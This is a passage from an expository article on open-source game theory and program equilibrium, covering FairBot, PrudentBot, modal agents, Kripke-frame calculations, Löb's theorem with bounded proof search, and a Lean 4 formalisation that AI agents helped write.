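They interpret both results as self-fulfilling prophecies and suggest that something similar could happen between organisations. Suppose each of two companies has a policy of cooperating once it is confident that the other will, and each has inspected the other's rules and staff. The companies could then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. Signing it could trigger the policies that make the prediction true, even though the statement would not be a contract and would add no means of enforcement. But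 companies that cooperate only because they know too little to predict defection might start defecting once they open their records to each other.

The analogy between companies and programs has limits. The reasoning behind Critch and colleagues' theorems requires a language that can express computations, a procedure for deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and a way to represent those derivations and the resources they use. A company's deliberations may not meet these requirements in any precise sense. Barasz and colleagues think governments and corporations may be more like their programs than individual people are, but do not think their results apply straightforwardly even to these.

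### Programs that use different formal systems

So far both programs have searched for proofs in PA, but two programmers working separately might also choose different axioms. Barasz and colleagues point out that their FairBots can still cooperate if there is some system S for which Löb's theorem holds, each program's system proves everything that S proves, and S can prove that they do. For example, one programmer could use PA and the other the standard axioms of set theory, because set theory proves everything about whole numbers that PA does.

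The two systems may even contradict each other. In Barasz and colleagues' example, one program searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, while the other uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. No consistent system could contain both axioms, but PA itself can serve as S.

Suppose Row's program uses the axiom that PA is inconsistent and Column's uses PA+1. Write □₁ for provability in Row's system, □₂ for provability in Column's, and □ for provability in PA. From the code of the two programs, PA proves

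□₁B → A and □₂A → B.

Every PA proof is also a proof in both larger systems. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, then Row's system proves B, so Row's program cooperates, and Column's system proves A, so Column's program cooperates. PA can carry out this reasoning, which gives

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both programs cooperate. Both programs can find that proof, which uses neither of the conflicting axioms.

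The shared system can be much weaker than PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of provability logic, which include Löb's theorem, also hold for a system called IΔ₀+Ω₁. This system allows induction only for statements in which every "for all" and "there exists" ranges over numbers up to a given bound, and it adds an axiom that x raised to the power log(x) exists for every x. The argument could therefore still work for two systems that share only IΔ₀+Ω₁, as long as IΔ₀+Ω₁ can prove that both systems extend it.

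A proof system can allow cooperation with programs that use other systems and still be a poor choice. If PA is consistent, Row's system is consistent too but unsound, and Column can exploit this in the version of the game that uses formulas instead of running programs. Column submits a formula that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, so it always defects if PA is consistent. Row's system proves that PA is inconsistent and therefore that Column's formula cooperates, so Row's FairBot cooperates and Row gets 0.

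This exploit works only because Column's condition covers proofs of every length. If an opponent halts and defects, a step-by-step record of its run gives a proof in PA that it defects. No consistent system that includes PA can then prove that the opponent cooperates. So an opponent that always halts cannot exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system is consistent, even if that system is unsound.

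### Would FairBot gain by defecting at the last moment?

Causal decision theory judges an action by what the action itself causes. Critch uses two FairBots to raise a problem for it. The programs run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their actions at the same time. Row's program has found its proof and is about to print "cooperate", so nothing Column's computer prints can affect this. Column would apparently get 3 instead of 2 if its program printed "defect", so its FairBot seems to be making a mistake by cooperating.

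Critch replies that no program can achieve this outcome against FairBot. Row's FairBot reads the same code that determines Column's action, including any instruction added to change that action at the last minute. Suppose Column's owner adds an instruction to print "defect" after finding a proof that Row's program cooperates. Column's original code already made it defect without a proof, so it now defects in every case. Row's FairBot therefore finds no proof that Column's program cooperates, and defects as well. Column gets 1 instead of 2. Any other way of arranging a last-minute defection also fails, because FairBot is unexploitable.

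The reply assumes that the code Row's program reads is the code that produces Column's action. If someone could intercept Column's output and change "cooperate" to "defect", Column would get 3. But that would no longer be a program game, because in a program game the submitted programs determine the actions. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setup.

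Critch compares the case to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside, yet players who take only the closed box usually leave with far more. In the program game, Column's FairBot likewise benefits from its decision before making it, because Row's program has already predicted the decision from Column's code. Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's source code.

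Causal decision theory works for Column's owner when choosing a program to submit, because that choice affects what Row's program does. If Row has submitted a FairBot, submitting another FairBot causes a payoff of 2 and submitting DefectBot causes a payoff of 1. The theory goes wrong for a program that applies it after the exchange of code and treats the opponent's action as already fixed. Such a program would always defect, since defecting yields 1 more whatever the opponent does, and against FairBot it would get 1. An owner who follows causal decision theory therefore has a reason to submit a program that does not follow it.

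## What does it mean not to depend on the opponent's implementation?

FairBot reads its opponent's code, yet a FairBot in Python cooperates with one in C++. Critch describes proof-based cooperation as "agnostic of the opponent's implementation", though FairBot still needs the code to tell CooperateBot from DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues make the idea precise by defining a class of agents that use the opponent's code only to prove statements about the opponent's actions. They show that these agents treat two opponents alike if PA can prove that the opponents act alike. We still assume that proofs may have any length.

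### Modal agents

A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable. Let Z be the opponent, and let Z(X) be the statement that Z cooperates with X. FairBot's rule is

FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot).

CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents. Their rules are simply "true" and "false", with no mention of Z.

Other rules can combine statements about Z using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and the box, as long as every statement about Z is inside a box. CUPOD, which cooperates unless PA proves that the opponent defects, meets this requirement. A program that cooperates "if the opponent cooperates" fails it because that condition is not inside a box.

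A rule can also refer to how Z acts towards other modal agents, such as DefectBot. To prevent circular definitions, each modal agent has a rank, and its rule can refer only to other agents of lower rank. A rank 0 agent, such as FairBot, can therefore refer only to how Z acts towards the agent itself.

### Why the wording of the code drops out

Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviorally equivalent if, for every possible opponent, PA proves that both take the same action against it. An agent is behavioral if it provably takes the same action against any two behaviorally equivalent opponents.

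Every modal agent is behavioral. In FairBot's case, if Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent, then PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot if and only if Z does. So if PA proves that either one cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that the other does, and FairBot therefore cooperates with both or with neither. The argument extends to all modal agents because, as *A primer on provability logic* explains, we can replace any statement with a provably equivalent one, even inside a box.

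CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy but not with Twin, an equivalent program that is worded differently. CliqueBot is therefore not behavioral, so it cannot be a modal agent. No formula about what an opponent provably does can express the condition "has the same text as this program".

Barasz and colleagues prove that when two agents are both modal, their actions towards each other depend only on their formulas. So the differences in wording that don't matter between two FairBots don't matter between any other two modal agents either.

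If only one of the agents is modal, only that agent's action is independent of how the other is written. Suppose Column submits an agent that cooperates with one particular FairBot text, written in Python, and defects against everything else. Row gets 2 by submitting that text but only 1 by submitting a FairBot in C++. FairBot's action still depends only on what Column's agent provably does, but Column's agent responds to how Row wrote FairBot.

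### Calculating the outcome on a chain of worlds

We can work out what two modal agents do without finding any proofs. The method uses a chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, an example of what logicians call a Kripke frame. At each world, every statement is either true or false, and the box follows one rule:

**□p is true at a world if p is true at all lower-numbered worlds.**

There are no worlds below world 0, so □p is true there for every p, even if p is "0 = 1". World 0 therefore describes what would be true if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. At world 1, "PA proves 0 = 1" is false, because 0 = 1 is false at world 0, but "PA proves that PA proves 0 = 1" is still true. That statement becomes false at world 2, and one more statement of this kind becomes false at each higher world.

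If PA is sound, all of these claims are false, so an agent's real action is the one it takes at all sufficiently high worlds. Barasz and colleagues express the same idea by evaluating each match on the assumption that PA is consistent, that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

The table shows three matches, with C for "cooperates" and D for "defects".

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
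|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against a copy of itself | C | C | C | C | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | defects |
| CUPOD against a copy of itself | D | D | D | D | defects |

At any world, FairBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at all lower worlds. There are no worlds below world 0, so FairBot cooperates with every opponent there. Against a copy of itself, it cooperates at world 1 because the copy cooperates at world 0, and the same reasoning applies at every higher world. This agrees with the proof from Löb's theorem.

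DefectBot defects at every world, including world 0, so FairBot defects against it from world 1 on. FairBot cooperates at world 0, but this does not affect the real outcome. Arbital's *Modal combat* writes the result of this match as □⊥, where ⊥ stands for a false statement such as 0 = 1. This means that FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA were inconsistent.

We can fill in each row from left to right because a box refers only to lower worlds. This is why every statement about the opponent must be inside a box. Without one, as in "cooperate if the opponent cooperates", each agent's action at world 0 would depend on the other's action at the same world.

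The rows also show how strong a system we need to prove the result. If an agent takes the same action at every world, PA proves it. If the action is the same from world 1 on, PA+1 proves it, and if it is the same from world 2 on, PA+2 proves it. (PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on for PA+3 and beyond.) For instance, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not.

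*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why every row eventually settles on one action. As we move up the chain, □p can change only once, from true to false, because a single world where p is false makes □p false at every world above it. A modal agent's rule combines a finite number of boxes, so its action can change only a finite number of times. According to Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, calculations of this kind reduce formulas to combinations of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on.

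LaVictoire and colleagues mention a Haskell program that does such calculations efficiently. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is, in general, PSPACE-complete, so some long formulas probably take an impractical amount of time. *A primer on provability logic* notes that the program was still fast enough to check the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

The chain can also show that two rules are equivalent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes an agent that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that this agent cooperates, then the opponent cooperates". This agent is equivalent to FairBot, although its rule looks different. Suppose the opponent cooperates at worlds 0 to 4 and defects at world 5. The proposed agent cooperates up to world 5, so "PA proves that this agent cooperates" is true at world 5. Since the opponent defects there, the implication is false,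 and the agent defects from world 6 on, as FairBot does. The same author later acknowledged the equivalence in *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

### PrudentBot

An agent can ignore how its opponent's owner wrote the code without being cooperative. DefectBot does so and never cooperates. FairBot cooperates with many opponents, including CooperateBot, and Barasz and colleagues consider that last case a waste. FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot and could get 3 by defecting. They therefore define PrudentBot, which requires an additional proof:

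```
PrudentBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

The additional proof separates opponents that cooperate with everyone from opponents that cooperate selectively. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

On the chain, PrudentBot cooperates at a world if and only if the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot at all lower worlds and defects against DefectBot at all lower worlds except world 0. The second condition leaves out world 0 because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, which is false there.

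| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | cooperates |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | cooperates |
| CooperateBot against DefectBot | C | C | C | C | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | defects |

FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 on, so it passes PrudentBot's test. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore cooperate with each other at every world. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 1, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from world 2 on. PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, because it acts the same way against DefectBot as FairBot does.

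These results give Row the following payoffs.

| Row submits | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than any of the other agents.

### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

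A version of PrudentBot that searches for both proofs in PA never finds the proof it needs that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove this because it cannot rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

| Both searches use PA | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed PrudentBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D | defects |
| FairBot against changed PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | defects |

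World 0 now counts in the test, and FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there, so the changed version defects from world 1 on. FairBot then defects from world 2 on. Barasz and colleagues point out that the changed version would also stop cooperating with itself.

The changed version would defect against every modal agent. At world 0 all boxes are true, whatever they contain, so a modal agent takes the same action there against every opponent. The changed version would cooperate only if its opponent both cooperated with it and defected against DefectBot at world 0, which no modal agent can do.

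Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable. One such agent cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, it cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 on. PrudentBot defects against this agent because the PA+1 test includes world 1, where the agent still cooperates with DefectBot. With PA+2, the test would start at world 2, and the two agents would cooperate.

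### Why it tests the opponent against a third agent

PrudentBot has rank 1 because its rule mentions DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

Suppose X has rank 0 and achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. If X defected against FairBot at any world, FairBot would defect at every world above it. So X must cooperate with FairBot at every world, and FairBot then also cooperates with X at every world. X's rule uses only the opponent's actions towards X, and these are the same for FairBot and CooperateBot, so X must cooperate with both. To tell them apart, an agent has to look at how they act towards another agent.

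In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one commenter finds the choice of DefectBot for this test "a little hacked". In the commenter's view, what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot itself defected. The post's author proposed a version without a third agent. It cooperates if the opponent would both cooperate given a proof that the agent cooperates and defect given a proof that the agent defects.

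The author then noticed a problem with this version when the opponent is FairBot. At world 0, every statement is provable, including that the agent defects, but FairBot cooperates anyway. The agent's condition therefore fails from world 1 on.

The theorem about rank 0 shows that adjusting the formula would not help. The proposed rule refers to the agent's own action as well as the opponent's, but Barasz and colleagues show that any such rule is equivalent to one that leaves out the agent's own action, provided both actions appear only inside boxes. The proposal is therefore a rank-0 agent. DefectBot may be an arbitrary choice of third agent, but a modal agent cannot do what PrudentBot does without referring to some third agent.

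### Opponents that cooperate without a proof

Behavioral equivalence requires a proof that two agents act alike, not just that they do. If PA is consistent, the agent that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1 always acts like CooperateBot. Yet FairBot defects against it, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the agent cooperates.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Real action |
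|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent against FairBot | D | C | C | C | cooperates |
| FairBot against the agent | C | D | D | D | defects |

A single defection by the opponent at world 0 makes FairBot defect at every higher world. FairBot therefore disregards only those differences in implementation that provably don't affect the opponent's behaviour.

The same can happen with ordinary mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Suppose an agent cooperates if and only if the conjecture is true. If it is true but PA cannot prove it, the agent cooperates with FairBot and gets 0.

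If a program halts, the record of its run proves what it does, so FairBot can fail to prove that such a program cooperates only when the proof search has a limit. For example, if a program checks Goldbach's conjecture up to some enormous number and cooperates if it finds no exception, the shortest proof that it cooperates may be too long for FairBot to find. An owner who wants FairBot to cooperate can use any language and any variable names, but should write a program whose behaviour is easy to prove.

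### Is there a best modal agent?

No program does best against every possible opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X's exact text and cooperates with everything else. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while DefectBot gets 3. If X is itself DefectBot, a reworded DefectBot gets 3.

Modal agents cannot single out a text like this, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding a best agent even among them, each with an example.

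TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. To get TrollBot to cooperate, an agent has to cooperate with DefectBot, which gives the agent a payoff of 0 in that game. TrollBot doesn't cooperate with itself, since it defects against DefectBot.

More generally, if two modal agents act differently against at least one modal opponent, then for each of them there is a modal agent that cooperates with it and defects against the other. So neither can do at least as well as the other against all modal agents. Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is true only for a limited set of opponents, such as the four in the payoff table.

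JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two take the same action against everyone. But JustBot contains a stored copy of FairBot's code, while FairBot refers to its own code. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can therefore exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates, which leaves JustBot's owner with 0. Modal agents cannot do this, because they must treat JustBot and FairBot alike. JustBot would therefore score as well as FairBot in a comparison based only on matches between modal agents, even though only FairBot is unexploitable.

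The last obstacle is that a modal agent has limited ability to predict complicated opponents. For any number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. On the chain, it defects at worlds 0 through K. At each later world, it cooperates as long as the opponent cooperated with it at every world from K up to the previous one. The table shows the case K = 2.

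| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot_2 against CooperateBot | D | D | D | C | C | cooperates |
| WaitFairBot_2 against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D | defects |
| FairBot against WaitFairBot_2 | C | D | D | D | D | defects |

WaitFairBot_K acts exactly like DefectBot up to world K. Suppose a modal agent defects against DefectBot from some world n on. If K is at least n, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K, so WaitFairBot_K never starts cooperating with it. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

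A stronger proof system only postpones the problem. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+3 would ignore worlds 0 to 2 and cooperate with WaitFairBot_2, but not with WaitFairBot_3.

Going beyond modal agents doesn't remove every limit. *infinite modal combat some observations* considers agents whose actions need not come from a single modal formula. Even among these, one attractive agent cannot exist. This agent, TailBot, would eventually settle on cooperation against exactly those opponents that eventually settle on cooperation with it. If TailBot existed, we could reverse its actions to get EpimenidesBot, which eventually settles on defection against exactly those opponents that eventually settle on cooperation with EpimenidesBot. Two copies of EpimenidesBot playing each other would then settle on cooperation only if they settled on defection.

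Barasz and colleagues left open whether some weaker definition of "best" might work. A later commenter on Arbital's page thought the evidence was against there being a deeply useful one. The commenter had moved on to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and regarded modal agents mainly as a way to illustrate basic ideas in decision theory.

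### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

PrudentBot's main advantage over FairBot is that it gets 3 instead of 2 against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues argue that preferring FairBot because it doesn't take advantage of a trusting opponent comes from thinking of programs as people. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could in theory mutate and make its host seriously ill, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return for its "cooperation".

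The example shows that defecting against an unconditional cooperator is sometimes right. It is less convincing if a person or a company chose to submit CooperateBot, because they would get 0 instead of 2, whereas the virus has no interests that we care about. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if we cared about viruses as much as about our friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that this applies far more to humans than to viruses. Row should defect against CooperateBot if the payoff table includes everything Row cares about, but in a real case the table may leave out something that matters.

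Exploiting CooperateBot can also lower an agent's score. Suppose a modal agent cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. Against this agent, FairBot gets 2, while PrudentBot gets 1 because it defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, and doubt that TrollBot or JustBot would arise naturally. An agent that rewards cooperation with CooperateBot is harder to dismiss, because people who want to protect programs like CooperateBot would have a reason to submit it.

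## Does the result hold when proof search is limited?

No computer can run FairBot as we have described it. FairBot defects if PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates, but a computer can only check possible proofs one at a time, and there are infinitely many. Against DefectBot, the search never finds a proof and never ends, so FairBot never picks an action. It would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end. MIRI reports that some readers objected to the earlier work's use of an oracle and worried that some of its results would not hold for finite computations.

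A real program has to stop searching at some point. FairBot_k stops after it has checked every text of at most k characters:

```
FairBot_k(opponent_code):
    if PA has a proof of at most k characters that
       "the opponent cooperates with FairBot_k":
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

FairBot_k always halts and, like FairBot, is unexploitable if PA is sound. Whether it cooperates depends on k. FairBot_10 defects against both CooperateBot and a copy of itself, because ten characters are too few to prove that either cooperates. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, more than enough to prove a statement as simple as "DefectBot always defects".

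It is less clear that any k is large enough for two copies of FairBot_k to cooperate. The proof of Löb's theorem combines proofs and adds proofs about proofs, and each step makes the text longer. The result has to fit into k characters even though it describes a search through all proofs of that length. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected the limited programs to cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "honestly a little suspicious". In 2016 he published a proof that covers FairBot_k and similar programs, but not every modal agent. Barasz and colleagues had justified their unlimited agents by saying that limited versions existed, but in 2021 they updated their paper to say that the corresponding results for limited agents were still unproved.

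### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Let □_n a mean that a has a proof of at most n characters. To tell whether a proof fits within a limit, we need to track two things that add to its length.

Writing the limit k in binary takes about lg k digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. A limit of a thousand takes 10 digits and a limit of a million takes 20, so the length of statements about FairBot_k grows very slowly as k increases. If a single proof covers every k, we can turn it into a proof about one particular k by inserting the number, which adds at most a fixed multiple of lg k characters.

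The other source of overhead is proofs about proofs. If a statement has a proof of n characters, PA can prove that this proof exists, but the second proof may be longer. Critch bounds the length of the second proof by e(n), where e is called a "proof expansion function". PA must also be able to prove that the bound holds, i.e. that □_n a implies □_e(n) □_n a.

His parametric bounded Löb theorem is about a statement p[k] that mentions a number k, and a function f that sets the length limit:

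**Suppose PA proves that, for every k, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k]. If f grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p[k] for every k above k̂.**

How fast f must grow depends on e, because f(k) must eventually exceed e(C lg k) for every constant C. If e is linear, for example e(n) = 10n, then f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, which both (lg k)² and k do. If e were exponential, e(C lg k) would be a power of k, and FairBot_k's limit of k characters would be too small for the argument to work.

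Critch and colleagues restate the theorem for linear expansion with a definition that is too weak, because it only requires f to exceed some positive multiple of lg k. This allows f(k) = (lg k)/1000, and a proof that short could not contain the number k. PA could then show that p[k] has no proof within the limit, so the theorem's assumption would hold even for a false p. The proof works if f outgrows every multiple of lg k.

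The proof follows the same steps as the ordinary one but uses a second, smaller limit g(k) for the self-referential sentence. The function g must outgrow every multiple of lg k, while e(g(k)) must stay well below f(k). For FairBot_k, f(k) is k, and if expansion is linear, g(k) can be the square root of k. The self-referential sentence ψ[k] means "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]". In the table, C is a constant large enough to cover the routine steps.

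| | What PA can prove | Length of the proof it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ[k] is equivalent to "if □_g(k) ψ[k], then p[k]". | at most C lg k for a particular k |
| 2 | If ψ[k] has a proof within g(k), then "if □_g(k) ψ[k], then p[k]" also has a proof. | g(k) + C lg k |
| 3 | If ψ[k] has a proof within g(k), then the statement □_g(k) ψ[k] has a proof too. | e(g(k)) |
| 4 | If ψ[k] has a proof within g(k), then p[k] has a proof, which joins the proofs from lines 2 and 3. | g(k) + e(g(k)) + C lg k |
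| 5 | For large k, the length in line 4 is below f(k), so the assumption of the theorem gives p[k]. Therefore □_g(k) ψ[k] → p[k], which is what ψ[k] means. | one fixed proof of ψ[k] for all large k |
| 6 | Inserting a particular k into that proof gives a proof of ψ[k] that fits within g(k), if k is large. | C lg k |
| 7 | Lines 5 and 6 together give p[k] for all large k. | one fixed proof for all large k |

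Suppose, for illustration, that C is 100 and e(n) is 10n. For k = 5 million, g(k) is about 2,236. The proof of ψ[k] in line 6 takes about 2,225 characters, just under g(k). The proof of p[k] in line 4 takes about 27,000 characters, far below the limit of 5 million. With these constants, the argument works when k is about 5 million or more. A real proof system would have different constants, and the theorem shows only that some threshold exists.

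To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot_k, let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) be k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's assumption holds. PA therefore has one proof that p[k] holds for every k above some threshold. Inserting a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k characters, so for large k the resulting proof of p[k] fits within k characters, and both copies find it and cooperate.

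Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that k̂ might be a nonstandard number, one of the extra numbers in larger number systems that also satisfy PA's axioms. FairBot_k would then need infinitely many steps to find its proof. But k̂ is an ordinary number in Critch's theorem, which states that PA proves p[k] for every k above k̂. FairBot_k also checks actual texts of finite length, so the other number systems don't affect its search.

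### Programs with different texts and different limits

Two programmers who work separately will probably choose different limits and write different code. This causes a new problem, because a proof about an opponent has to specify the opponent's program. If that program is long, even stating that it cooperates may take more characters than the limit allows.

Critch deals with this by letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. If that code has L characters, the program searches through proofs of up to k + G(L) characters, where G is an increasing function. He calls a program A_k "G-fair" if PA proves, for every k and every opponent, that A_k cooperates with the opponent whenever some proof of at most k + G(L) characters shows that the opponent cooperates with A_k.

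A FairBot that searches up to k + G(L) characters is G-fair by construction. CooperateBot is also G-fair because it always cooperates, so a G-fair program can be exploitable. PrudentBot is not G-fair because, to cooperate, it also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The robust cooperation theorem in Critch's preprint applies to any two G-fair programs A and B, provided that

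G(L) > 6 f(2^L)

for some f that grows fast enough for the bounded Löb theorem. It says that there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r. The programs can be in different languages, search in different orders and have very different limits.

The term 2^L allows the limits to differ. B_n's code contains the number n, which takes about lg n digits, so L is at least about lg n and 2^L is at least about n. A_m's limit therefore grows with n as well as m. If A_m's limit were fixed at m characters, B's owner could choose an n with more than m digits, and A_m could not read any proof that contained n written out in full.

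Suppose proof expansion is linear and we choose f(k) = (lg k)². Then f(2^L) is L², so G(L) must exceed 6L². For an opponent of 1,000 characters, A_m must allow proofs more than 6 million characters longer than its basic limit m, or about 1,200 pages at 5,000 characters a page. For an opponent of 10,000 characters, the extra length rises to 600 million characters. A slower-growing function such as f(k) = (lg k)^1.1 reduces the extra length for the 1,000-character opponent to about 12,000 characters. But this f outgrows a large multiple of lg k only at a much larger k, so the argument only works from a higher threshold.

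*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), the journal version of the paper, also pairs a bounded form of Löb's theorem with a theorem on cooperation. It says that the bounded form applies to formal verification software and theorem provers, as well as to programs in games. The formula 6f(2^L) comes from the 2016 preprint. When Critch and colleagues restate the journal's version of Löb's theorem, they fix the expansion as linear and require the assumption □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] only for k above some starting value, so the theorem still applies if the implication fails for small limits.

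### No limit works for every pair

By the cooperation theorem, any two G-fair programs cooperate when k is above some threshold. The theorem does not establish a single threshold that works for all pairs, so an owner who has to choose k before seeing the opponent's program has no guarantee that k is large enough.

No threshold can work for all pairs if PA is sound and G is computable. Given any program M, let B be a program that runs M and then acts as a G-fair FairBot. If M halts, PA can prove this from the record of its run, so B is G-fair. Suppose a single threshold worked for all pairs, and let A be a FairBot with a limit above it. Whenever M halts, A would find a proof that B cooperates, with a maximum length we can calculate from B's code. If M never halts, B never cooperates and no such proof exists. We could then find out whether M halts by checking every text up to that length for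 such a proof. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every M, so no such threshold exists.

With limited search, a cooperative program can lose out because of how its owner wrote it. Critch and colleagues give the example of opponents made of "spaghetti code", which is so tangled that FairBot_k can't analyse it within its limit and so defects. If such an opponent cooperates anyway, its owner gets 0. They see an advantage in this, because it rewards owners whose programs are easy to verify. The limit also weakens the result that FairBot treats any two opponents alike if PA can prove that they act alike, which now holds only if the proof is short enough.

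The chain of worlds gives the agents' actions but not the lengths of the proofs, so it doesn't help in choosing k. Critch and colleagues list two related open problems. The first is to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof length. The second is to use that logic to extend the Haskell program that calculates match outcomes, so that it also reports how long each search has to be.

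### A short proof can still be hard to find

The theorems limit the length of a proof but not the time it takes to find one. Critch and colleagues' program searches through possible proofs in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^2000 texts of 1,000 characters, and each additional character multiplies the number by 100. Oesterheld has pointed out that the search could take too long for the method to be usable in practice.

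Critch and colleagues reply that programs don't have to search for proofs in alphabetical order. If both programs first try the proof that they will cooperate, the search takes a tiny fraction of a second. The bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Trying a suggested proof first also doesn't make a program exploitable, since the program still checks whether the proof is valid.

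Searching in a better order helps only when a proof exists. Before FairBot_k defects, it has to rule out every text up to its length limit, so it takes just as long to defect against DefectBot in any order. A time limit would solve this, but then a short proof would have to exist and the search would have to reach it in time. PA would have to prove that the search reaches it in time, and that proof would depend on how the programmer wrote the search.

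Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how fast verification is and how much the programs can differ. They expect practical versions to use the kind of guided search found in HOL and Coq, two systems for writing and checking formal proofs. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two such programs until both cooperate. They also ask how different the two programs could be.

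### A version checked by computer

Critch's theorems apply to any proof system that meets certain efficiency conditions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead defines one particular system and proves the properties it needs. The system consists of PA, two symbols for the actions, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols it contains.

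Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A. M. Berns had already formalised the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean in 2026, but with unlimited proof search. Duclaux and colleagues believe theirs is the first formalisation with limited proof search. It has about 159,000 lines and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took around two months to develop.

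Agents based on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the code, and the researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Lean's kernel, the part of the software that verifies proofs, checked every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the models. But the kernel doesn't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions on which all their results depend, and they also rely on an existing library of mathematical logic.

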